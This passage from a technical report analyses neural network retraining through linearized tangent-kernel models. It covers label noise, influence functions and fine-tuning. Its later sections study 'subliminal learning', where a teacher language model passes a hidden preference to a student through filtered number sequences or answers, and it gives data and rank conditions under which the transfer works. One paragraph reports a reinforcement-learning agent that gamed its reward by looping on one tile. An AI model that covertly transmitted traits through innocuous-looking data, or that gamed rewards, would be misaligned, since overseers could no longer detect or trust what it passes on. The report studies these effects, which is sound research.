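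The ImageNet measurement is even further from the formula. Adam's steps are roughly the same size however large the gradients are, unless the gradients are tiny, so doubling the noise would double the gradients but barely change the steps. Over about 785 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁸, each weight can move by about 8 millionths. In single precision, the usual default, a 10⁻⁸ step is too small to change any weight above 0.25 in magnitude. The result therefore mostly reflects how strongly the outputs respond to weight changes of a given size, and includes little of the amplification by 1/s_i².

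### The U-shaped relation with test loss

A network with low TPV can still predict poorly. Arpit trained fully connected networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with different amounts of dropout or label smoothing. As regularization increased from zero, TPV and test loss at first fell together. Once regularization was too strong for the networks to fit their training data, TPV kept falling but test loss rose. None of the weight decay values tested caused underfitting, so in those runs TPV and test loss only fell together.

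A similar pattern appeared within one training run. Arpit trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with 30% of the labels wrong and measured training-set TPV every five epochs. TPV rose until about epoch 125 of 200, around the time the network had fitted its labels, and then fell while validation accuracy improved. The peak could help locate this transition without validation labels. However, the learning rate was also decaying over those epochs, which often improves accuracy by itself, so TPV and accuracy may not be directly related.

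Part of the U may come from how TPV was measured. In these CIFAR-10 experiments, the noise had a standard deviation of 10% of the network's average absolute output, and the procedure doesn't divide TPV by the noise variance. Label smoothing limits how large the outputs get. With ten classes, the ideal gap between the correct class's logit and the others is 5.25 at a smoothing of 0.05 and 0.75 at 0.9. If the networks come close to these gaps, the noise variance falls about fiftyfold between the two settings, and TPV would fall by the same factor even if the Jacobian didn't change. Overconfident networks have large outputs, which raise the noise, and they also tend to have high cross-entropy loss on new images. Dividing TPV by the noise variance would show how much of the relation remains. This problem doesn't affect the MobileNetV2 comparison, which used a fixed noise level.

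### Are wide networks well conditioned?

Theory guarantees that the smallest eigenvalue of a sufficiently wide network's kernel stays above zero, but the condition number can still be large. For MobileNetV2, the condition number of JJᵀ seems to be at least 10⁶. Even in an infinitely wide network with one output, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples, as noted earlier, so for 4,000 images it is at least on the order of 4,000. Having ten outputs per image doesn't change the ratio, because in this limit each eigenvalue appears ten times. The spread Arpit reports is 250 to 25,000 times larger than 4,000.

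Depth and initialization could account for some of the excess. *A new initialisation to Control Gradients in Sinusoidal Neural network* (2025) finds that networks with sine activations become extremely ill-conditioned as depth increases under two common initializations. The measurements used only ten input points, so the problem doesn't require a large training set. For other activation functions and a carefully chosen weight scale, Terjék and González-Sánchez (2025) prove in *MLPs at the EOC* that the condition number of an infinitely wide network's kernel converges to a limit as depth grows, and that it converges faster with the absolute-value function than with ReLU. Their bounds also depend on the angles between inputs, so similar images remain a problem at any width.

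Training changes the spectrum too. *How Learnable Grids Recover Fine Detail in Low Dimensions* (2025) compares tangent-kernel spectra before and after training at a width of 512. Eigenvalues that started low ended much higher, and networks with different input encodings had similar spectra before training but different ones afterward. A bound at random initialization may therefore be of little use for understanding w*. However, the kernel stayed roughly constant over the second half of training, which is more encouraging for a linear approximation around the trained network.

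Some results that seem to contradict the theory describe a different matrix. *Condition Numbers and Eigenvalue Spectra of Shallow Networks on Spheres* (2025) gives sharp estimates for a matrix that compares hidden units with each other across all possible inputs, extending an earlier finding that its condition number grows as a power of the width. It grows because extra units increasingly resemble existing ones, so more combinations of weights have almost no effect. The tangent kernel compares training examples instead. Each new unit adds a matrix with no negative eigenvalues to the kernel, so before any rescaling, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue cannot fall. It can therefore rise as the network widens, even while the condition number of the first matrix grows.

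Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) report in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* that for many modern networks and datasets, the Jacobian with respect to the last layer's weights has many small singular values and is close to losing rank. They also point out that gradient descent stopped early acts as though the smallest of these values were zero. The full Jacobian's singular values need not be as small, because every other layer adds a non-negative term to the kernel.

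Their experiments suggest how much such modes matter. They displaced the weights of a linearized network at random, trained it to reproduce the original outputs, and measured uncertainty by the spread that remained in its outputs on new inputs. That spread comes from the null space and from modes too weak for training to correct. Displacing only the last layer worked about as well as displacing every weight. On a GPT-2 model classifying film reviews, for example, the two versions scored 0.823 and 0.842 at separating correct from incorrect predictions, a difference within the variation between runs. The last-layer version was about ten times faster.

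None of these measurements includes both the singular values of a large trained network and its alignments B_ii. Having both would settle whether the weak modes matter for label noise. A feasible test is to train one architecture at several widths on about 1,000 images, then decompose J at each trained network and record both quantities. If B_ii falls as fast as s_i² along the weak modes, an ill-conditioned network can still have low TPV. If it doesn't, long retraining on noisy labels should show a sensitivity that doesn't appear in the short runs.

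### Displacing the weights early and late in training

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how a small displacement of the weights changes where training ends. They trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, displaced the copy's weights and trained both versions to the end on identical batches. They then measured the loss barrier, which is the largest amount by which the training loss along the straight line between the two final sets of weights exceeds a linear interpolation of the losses at its ends. The linearized model can't have a positive barrier because its loss is convex, so a positive barrier shows that the linear approximation fails somewhere between the two networks.

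For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, displacing the initial weights by 0.01% of their size produced a large barrier. Even changing a single weight was enough. The same displacements had much less effect when applied just 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only displacements of about 10% of the initial weight scale produced a barrier. Retraining from w* resembles the late case, so these results support treating it as a local problem.

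The direction of the displacement mattered less at the start than later. Kwok and colleagues compared random displacements with displacements along the gradient of a random batch, and the networks tolerated the random ones better. This fits the distinction between strong and weak modes, since a random displacement lies mostly in null and weak directions, while a gradient is weighted towards the strong ones.

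Kwok and colleagues also varied the training settings. A longer learning-rate warm-up and larger batches made training more stable, while Adam and weight decay made it less so. The single change that improved stability most was using a shallower, wider network with a similar number of weights. They speculate that this network trains more like a linearized model, but the experiment changed depth and width together, so it doesn't separate their effects. Even with a longer warm-up, displacing this network at initialization still caused barriers.

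Pretrained networks were far more stable than random ones, but longer pretraining didn't always help. On two of five language tasks, the BERT checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. The language model OLMo was also sometimes less stable after longer pretraining when fine-tuned on mathematics problems.

Kwok and colleagues expected the distance between the two copies to grow exponentially if the system were linear, but it didn't. That expectation applies where the loss curves downward. Around an exact fit at a stable learning rate, the linearized model predicts that displacements shrink or stay the same. The ResNet-20 results are stronger evidence against linearity. In any linear system, doubling the initial displacement doubles the final one, but the distance curves for ResNet-20 were nearly indistinguishable across displacement sizes.

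The absence of a loss barrier doesn't prove that a network is nearly linear. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks independently and averaged each pair's weights. At ordinary widths, the averaged network performed badly. At 16 times the usual width for VGG-11 and 32 times for ResNet-20, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within about 3 percentage points of the originals. The loss barrier also almost disappeared after they rescaled the outputs.

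The linearized model doesn't explain this result, because in that model averaging two sets of weights averages their outputs, so no rescaling would be needed. Ito and colleagues found that each layer of the averaged network computes approximately the sum of the two original networks' activity, halved once for each layer up to that point. With 11 layers and no normalization, the final output would be about a thousandth of the average output. The two networks can coexist because each one's weights map the other's activity to nearly zero, which requires low-rank weight matrices. When weaker weight decay left the matrices with a higher rank, the effect disappeared even in wide networks.

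### Moving along flat directions

Gradient descent in the linearized model never moves into the null space of J, so running it doesn't show how much the solutions there differ. Huang and colleagues explore those solutions with the undirected walks described earlier, and they can also steer toward a chosen property. To do this, they take the gradient of a score for that property and multiply its component along each mode by μ/(s_i² + μ), in this report's notation. This multiplier is one minus the factor by which a ridge penalty of size μ damps the mode, so it suppresses strong modes and leaves components in the null space unchanged.

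They applied this to a vision transformer with 22 million weights, trained to classify ImageNet images. They steered it toward internal representations unlike its original ones while holding its outputs nearly fixed on 512 photographs. With 1,000 outputs per photograph, J has 512,000 rows, so at least 97% of the dimensions of weight space are null for that set, and it is unsurprising that the outputs there could be preserved. However, accuracy on ImageNet, which they did not use as a constraint, fell by less than 1%. The weights changed by only 1.3% of their length, but the representations became less similar to the original ones than those of an untrained network.

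Small moves through flat directions can thus reorganize a network's internal computation with little effect on familiar tasks, but they can still affect its behaviour under other conditions. In the recurrent memory networks, one steered solution was less robust when the researchers disturbed its internal state, and another lost its memories over long delays. Huang and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning and preserved their reward instead of their outputs, which allows much larger changes in behaviour. In a simulated boat race, three of ten runs ended with an agent that collected reward by repeatedly crossing one tile instead of completing the course.

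They also trained convolutional networks of different widths on subsets of CIFAR-100. They counted a direction as flat if moving the weights along it by 1% of their norm barely changed the outputs. The share of flat directions grew with width and shrank as the number of classes increased. Some of the growth with width is automatic, because the rank of J can't exceed the number of training outputs, however many weights there are. Curvature along the directions the method followed generally fell with width. Neither trend shows whether the weakest nonzero modes get stronger.

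### Removing a training example

Influence functions use the same inverse to estimate how a trained network would change without one of its examples. Suppose training has minimized the squared error plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w − w_0‖² on distance from some starting weights w_0. Let e_j be the remaining error on example j and g_j the gradient of its output. The estimated weight change is

δ = (JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹g_j e_j.

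Weak modes can make this estimate large and hard to compute, as they do for label noise. The formula also still includes the removed example in JᵀJ. In the linearized model, the true change is δ/(1 − h_j), where h_j = g_jᵀ(JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹g_j measures how strongly the example determines its own prediction. If h_j is close to one, the estimate is much too small.

In the running example, raising both targets by 0.3 and retraining with λ = 0.01 and w_0 = w* raises the first output by almost 0.3 and the second by 0.15. Retraining without the first example returns its output to the old value, but the influence function predicts a fall of only 0.0003. Retraining without the second example lowers its output by 0.15, and the influence function predicts half of that. At an exact fit without a penalty, every e_j is zero, so every influence estimate is zero too. A zero estimate is correct when training continues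 from w*, which already fits the remaining examples, but not necessarily when the network is retrained from scratch.

Tests of influence estimates on real networks have given mixed results. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones, and that width and weight decay also affected accuracy. Bae and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, separated the sources of the discrepancy between influence estimates and retraining, and studied how they vary with width and training time. They found that practical estimates often match retraining poorly, but do match a procedure that removes a training example's influence while penalizing changes in the weights and in the other predictions. These penalties damp weak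 modes, so an estimate can be accurate for this procedure but not for full retraining.

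## Evidence from fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning a pretrained language model is another case of retraining from a reference model. The pretrained weights are w*, the rows of J come from the new examples, and ε is the difference between the new targets and the model's current outputs. This difference is usually much larger than the label noise in the earlier experiments, so it's less clear that the linearized model applies.

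### How linear is fine-tuning?

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) introduced the tangent-kernel account of language-model fine-tuning in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They extended the theory of very wide networks from random to pretrained starting weights, and proved that fine-tuning can follow a fixed kernel under certain conditions. One condition is a meaningful prompt, which makes the task resemble pretraining, for example by having the model classify a film review by filling in a missing word. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* that the 2023 experiments also included cases where the linearized model did not describe fine-tuning.

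Rahimi Afzal and colleagues try to enforce linearity instead of assuming it, by adding a penalty (λ/2)‖w − w*‖² on distance from the pretrained weights. They apply it only when a move back toward w* would lower the loss on the new data. In the linearized model, if training takes small full-batch steps from w*, each mode moves toward its target without overshooting, so a step back always raises the loss. The penalty can therefore act only when training departs from these conditions, for instance because of random batches.

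Their main theorem assumes that the penalty is always on. Let β be the largest singular value J reaches near w*, L the maximum rate at which J changes with the weights, and t the learning rate times the number of steps. For small steps, the outputs of the penalized network and of the linearized model then differ by at most

β²‖ε‖(1 + 2L‖ε‖/λ)(t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ).

This bound grows with training time and doesn't vanish even if the network is exactly linear (L = 0). The running example, with singular values 3 and 0.1, shows how loose it can be. Raise both targets by 0.3, with λ = 0.01 and η = 0.1:

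| Steps | Bound on the difference | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.0014 |
| 1,000 | 140 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 3,400 | 0.15 |

Neither model's outputs are ever farther from the targets than at the start, so the difference between the two models' outputs can't exceed 2‖ε‖, which is 0.85 here. After about 70 steps, the theorem's bound is weaker than this one.

The actual difference is nonzero because the proof compares a penalized network with a linearized model that has no penalty. Giving both models the same penalty fixes this, because the penalty then also pulls their outputs together. Nearly the same argument then bounds the difference at all times by 3.5Lβ²‖ε‖²/λ², which is zero for a linear model. This bound requires β and L to hold within a distance β‖ε‖/λ of w*.

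Rahimi Afzal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights. They used LoRA with rank 8, which adds to each adapted weight matrix a product BA in which A has eight rows. They trained with AdamW and cross-entropy loss, neither of which the theorem covers. The two tasks were CoLA, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and SST-2, judging whether a film review is positive.

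| Penalty λ | CoLA: difference from linearized model | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: difference from linearized model | SST-2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 80.2% | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| 5 | 1.39 | 80.4% | 2.64 | 91.5% |
| 50 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 1.71 | 89.3% |

The strongest penalty brought the network closest to its linearized model but reduced accuracy. Moderate penalties had little effect on CoLA, and on SST-2 a weak penalty left the two models further apart than no penalty did. The remaining differences were substantial. On SST-2, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions ranged from 0.32 to 0.58. The divergence between giving a label 95% probability and giving it 50% is about 0.49. So the experiment shows that a strong penalty makes fine-tuning more linear, but not that ordinary fine-tuning is close to linear.

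### The condition number as a predictor of LoRA performance

If fine-tuning were linear, the tangent kernel at w* would determine its course in advance. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues therefore tested whether the kernel's condition number predicts how well LoRA will work. They calculated the kernel on 32 training examples and added 10⁻⁴ to every eigenvalue, then fine-tuned for ten epochs. They compared four choices of which attention weights to adapt: the "key" matrices in three layers, or the "query" and "value" matrices in one, two or three layers.

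| Task | Condition number, keys | Accuracy, keys | Condition numbers, all four choices | Accuracies, all four choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 2,320 | 73.3% | 2,320 to 11,618 | 73.2% to 73.4% |
| SST-2 | 451 | 83.6% | 451 to 6,792 | 82.7% to 83.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 39 | 88.2% | 39 to 4,167 | 88.20% to 88.24% |
| IMDb reviews | 9.6 | 89.5% | 9.6 to 5,899 | 89.49% to 89.56% |

Tasks whose kernel had a lower condition number also had higher accuracy. Two other small language models, GPT-2 and OPT-125M, showed a similar pattern with one exception. But the four tasks differ in many ways besides the kernel, and those differences may explain the pattern. The condition number would be most useful for choosing which weights to train on a given task, but within a task it was only weakly related to accuracy. On IMDb, it varied by a factor of 600 while accuracy varied by 0.07 percentage points.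 SST-2 was the only task where accuracy followed the condition number across all four choices of weights, and accuracy there varied by less than one percentage point.

The theory, which bounds the training error of ridge regression, doesn't clearly predict the correlation between tasks either. The smallest eigenvalue was almost always close to zero in these experiments, so the condition number mainly measured the largest eigenvalue. Increasing the largest eigenvalue lets ridge regression fit more of the targets, which should lower the training error if it has any effect.

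The choice of layers also can't explain all the variation in the condition number. Training an extra layer can't lower the kernel's largest eigenvalue, because each layer's term is non-negative. Yet on IMDb the condition number fell from 5,899 to 1,277 when the researchers added a third layer to the first two. Because the smallest eigenvalue is near zero, something else must have differed between the two calculations, perhaps the adapters' random starting values.

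These results suggest that the condition number alone doesn't reliably predict performance, as one would expect if performance also depends on how the targets line up with the modes. A reliable predictor would be useful because calculating the kernel for Yelp took about four minutes, while fine-tuning took almost 13 hours.

### Subliminal learning

Targets that come from another copy of the same model are a special case because they line up with the modes in a known way. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers, discarding any answer that contained anything else. They then trained a student, copied from the same pretrained model, on these sequences, and afterwards it often named the owl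 as its favourite animal. Subliminal learning works best when teacher and student start from the same weights.

The linearized model offers an explanation. Suppose the teacher's weights are w* + d, and the student trains from w* to reproduce the teacher's outputs on some public inputs. Let J be the Jacobian for those inputs. The target shift is then ε = Jd, so u_i·ε = s_i(v_i·d), and the student's displacement along mode i after t steps is

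a_i(t) = (v_i·d)(1 − (1 − ηs_i²)^t).

The usual division by s_i cancels here because the target shift is itself small along weak modes. The student recovers the teacher's weight change along the strong modes first and the weak modes later, and never recovers the part in the null space.

In the running example, suppose the teacher's change is (1, 1, 1). With η = 0.1, the student's change is (1, 0.095, 0) after 100 steps and eventually (1, 1, 0). An output with gradient (0, 1, 1), which the student never trains on, rises by 2 in the teacher. In the student, it rises by 0.095 after 100 steps and by 1 at convergence. The trait transfers because the weights that produce it also affect the public outputs.

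Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, turn this into a measurement. They use a small ridge penalty to calculate the part of d that the public outputs reveal, then divide its first-order effect on the hidden behaviour by that of all of d. In the example, this ratio would be 0.5. They tested it on networks that classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The teacher learned to confuse trousers with sandals, and the student matched only the teacher's outputs for digits.

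| Network | Predicted visible share | Student's confusion rate relative to teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional networks | about 0 | about 0 |
| Small fully connected network | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Simulated quantum circuit | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The formula ranks the networks correctly but underestimates transfer. One possible reason is that the confusion rate counts final decisions, which don't necessarily change in proportion to the outputs. In a separate experiment where the visible share was close to one, transfer weakened when the teacher had moved too far from w*, as expected if the linear approximation had failed.

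### Why unrelated outputs can teach a task

Cloud and colleagues also found subliminal learning in a small network. They trained a teacher to classify digits, with no training targets for its three extra outputs. They then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only those three outputs on images of random noise, and the student learned to classify digits too.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, analyse this case with a kernel that links the extra outputs on noise to the class outputs on digits. The core of the argument is short. Suppose the teacher has taken one gradient step on its digit loss ℓ, so that d = −η_T∇ℓ. The student's first step is then ηJᵀJd, where J is the Jacobian of the extra outputs. To first order, this step changes the digit loss by

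∇ℓ·(ηJᵀJd) = −ηη_T‖J∇ℓ‖².

The change in the student's digit loss is never positive, so imitating the teacher on noise can't make the student worse at digits. It helps whenever a step along the digit gradient changes the extra outputs. This guarantee assumes that the teacher and student start with the same weights and each take a single step. When the teacher trains for longer, other examples and changes in J add terms that can be positive or negative.

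Li and colleagues also conclude that the number of extra outputs limits how many directions of the task can pass through the kernel, and that random noise works better than structured images because its gradients overlap with more of the task's gradients. The limit on directions applies to a single noise image. Using many images must largely overcome it, because three outputs were enough to teach ten classes in the original experiment. In the linearized model, each new image adds rows to J and so reveals more of d.

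### Sampled text as label noise

Language-model experiments on subliminal learning have usually needed tens of thousands of training sequences. This is either because a small set of sequences doesn't reveal the trait, or because it reveals the trait too noisily, since each token is one random draw from the teacher's distribution. Chen, Ding and colleagues distinguished between these explanations in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (October 2026), using Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

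The researchers made the trait a single steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal state at every token in most layers. The teacher's vector produced a preference for one animal. For each student, they froze all the model's weights and trained only a steering vector, starting from zeros, on the teacher's number sequences. Because they knew the teacher's vector, they could measure directly how much of it the student had recovered. One student trained on the sampled tokens, and another trained on the teacher's full probability distribution at every position in the same sequences.

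The linear account applies with d as the teacher's vector. For cross-entropy loss, the counterpart of JᵀJ also weights the outputs by the model's uncertainty. With s_i² defined from that matrix and the learning rate for a summed loss, the expected squared error along mode i after t steps is approximately

(1 − φ_i)²(v_i·d)² + φ_i²/s_i², where φ_i = 1 − (1 − ηs_i²)^t.

The first term is the part of the trait that the student hasn't yet learned. The second comes from sampling, and at convergence it equals 1/s_i², the label-noise formula with σ² = 1. Fitting a mode completely is therefore better than ignoring it only if (v_i·d)² is larger than 1/s_i². Doubling the data doubles every s_i², which makes weaker modes worth fitting. Training on full distributions instead of samples removes the second term.

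The first gradient is JᵀJd, which exaggerates the strong modes, so at the start of training the two students' gradients pointed in almost the same direction, and neither pointed close to the teacher's vector. With further training on full distributions, a few hundred sequences were enough to recover the vector almost exactly. After 10,000 steps on 500 sequences, the student had recovered 99% in the group of directions with the strongest modes and 77% in the group with the weakest. Its vector had a cosine similarity of 0.969 with the vector predicted by the linear formula.

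Students trained on sampled tokens fell well short of this even with tens of thousands of sequences. With 500 sequences, the error was lowest after 100 steps. By step 1,000 it was 2.8 times the error of a vector of zeros, so by this measure the training was worse than none. The best stopping point moved to 190 steps with 1,000 sequences, 330 with 2,000, 560 with 4,000 and 880 with 8,000. Sampling more answers to the same 500 prompts helped as much as adding new prompts, which supports the view that the extra data mainly averages out noise.

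This conclusion may not hold for ordinary fine-tuning. The Qwen student had only 3,584 trainable parameters, few enough for 500 sequences to constrain all of them. When a student trains billions of weights, its Jacobian also has a large null space, so a small dataset could fail to reveal the trait even without noise.

### When transfer occurs

Researchers have disagreed about whether subliminal learning needs LoRA and an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. In June 2026, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that it needs both. They tested Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with about seven or eight billion weights. Full fine-tuning produced no preference beyond the one each model already had. LoRA with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) didn't either, although its training loss was about as low as with Adam.

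Blank and colleagues traced the failure of SGD to a small fraction of the LoRA parameters, whose very large gradients dominate each step. When they froze the 10% of parameters that Adam had slowed most and used the same step-size scale for the rest, transfer occurred without Adam. This fits the linearized model, in which the strongest mode limits the learning rate and freezing the parameters with the largest gradients would raise that limit.

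In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (November 2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues showed that neither LoRA nor Adam is necessary for subliminal learning. They varied the amount of data and chose the best learning rate separately for each LoRA rank. After training on 25,800 sequences from a Qwen teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Transfer fell steadily as rank rose from 1 to 256. Nief and colleagues had earlier found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks, but they used one learning rate for all ranks, and it was far too low for the smallest ones.

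More data reduced the differences between ranks. With 10,000 sequences, students of rank 32 and above barely acquired the preference. With 500,000, students of every rank tested acquired it strongly, as did the fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning needed a million sequences to produce a preference for dogs. Training with SGD also worked when there were enough different sequences. At 4,500 steps, a rank-8 student trained with SGD acquired the preference from 100,000 sequences but not from 10,000 repeated 30 times. Training with AdamW produced the preference even with the repeated data.

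These results largely resolve the disagreement, because Blank and colleagues used 10,000 sequences in their main experiments, and Feng and colleagues also found little transfer under full fine-tuning at that scale. The size of rank's effect is less certain, because Feng and colleagues chose each learning rate to maximize transfer. When they instead chose it by prediction error on unseen number sequences, transfer still fell as rank increased for cats and dolphins, but there was little transfer for owls and dogs at any rank.

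### What the minimum-norm account explains

In the linearized model, new data helps more than repeated data because the student can recover only the part of d in the span of the rows of J, and repeating an example adds nothing to that span. In linear regression with p uncorrelated features and n < p examples, the minimum-norm solution recovers a fraction n/p of the true weights on average. Repetition does let the student learn more along the weak modes, which may be why the preference for cats kept rising slowly over 40 passes through the same data. At the higher ranks, the preference still stayed below the level produced by two passes through 25,800 different sequences.

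The same fraction suggests why low ranks need less data. A student that trains only q directions recovers n/q of the trait instead of n/p, provided those directions can express the whole trait. A random set of q directions contains on average only q/p of the teacher's change, so the student would again recover only n/p on average.

There is some evidence that one direction per layer can express a simple preference. Blank and colleagues found that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector. A rank-1 change to a weight matrix can add roughly the same vector at every token, as long as its input factor A picks out a feature of the internal state that stays nearly constant. More complex traits seem to need more directions. When Feng and colleagues used a teacher that answers in French if a question contains a female name,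 transfer was strongest at ranks 3 to 8.

The experiment with the French-answering teacher also shows that sampling noise can't be the full explanation. The students trained on the teacher's full next-token probabilities for about 90,000 sequences. Full fine-tuning matched these probabilities as well as LoRA did, but it didn't transfer the behaviour at any learning rate tested. This is possible in the linearized model because many weight changes reproduce the public outputs, and the shortest one needn't produce the trait.

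*Curvature-Guided LoRA* (Zheng and Proutiere, 2026) derives LoRA's solution in the linear approximation. LoRA has its own Jacobian, which is J multiplied by a matrix built from the starting values of A and B. Gradient descent reaches the smallest change in A and B that fits the targets as well as possible, but the resulting change in the full weight matrix need not be the smallest. The training outputs of LoRA and full fine-tuning then differ by exactly the part of ε that J can fit and LoRA's Jacobian can't. This formula applies to small movements of A and B, so it is unlikely to be accurate for the lowest ranks, which transferred best at very large learning rates.

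The effect of weight penalties doesn't follow from the linearized model around w*. In that model, a penalty on distance from w* is a ridge penalty, which only reduces the displacement along each mode. Feng and colleagues instead penalized the squared entries of A and B, the factors of the weight change BA. A rank-128 student trained on 10,000 sequences named the cat 78% of the time with this penalty and never without it. For a given product BA, the smallest possible value of ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) is the sum of the product's singular values, so the penalty favours low-rank changes. The student's weight changes had an effective rank of about 37 without the penalty and 1.4 with it.

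In a related experiment, Feng and colleagues penalized distance from the pretrained weights during full fine-tuning. The teacher preferred Catholicism and answered ordinary questions, and a filter removed any answers that mentioned Catholicism. The penalty raised transfer only from 14% to 21%. This penalty is closer to a ridge penalty, so the small effect is less surprising.

Two other findings remain unexplained. When the teacher's preference came from a trained steering vector instead of a prompt, 10,000 sequences were enough for a fully fine-tuned student to acquire it, and transfer was about equal at every LoRA rank. A stronger signal in the teacher's outputs might explain this, but nobody has measured how much of each teacher's change those outputs reveal. A Llama student also acquired a slight preference for cats from a Qwen teacher. It named the cat in a few percent of answers, compared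 with none of 1,000 before training. The linear account does not cover this case because the two models have no common w*.
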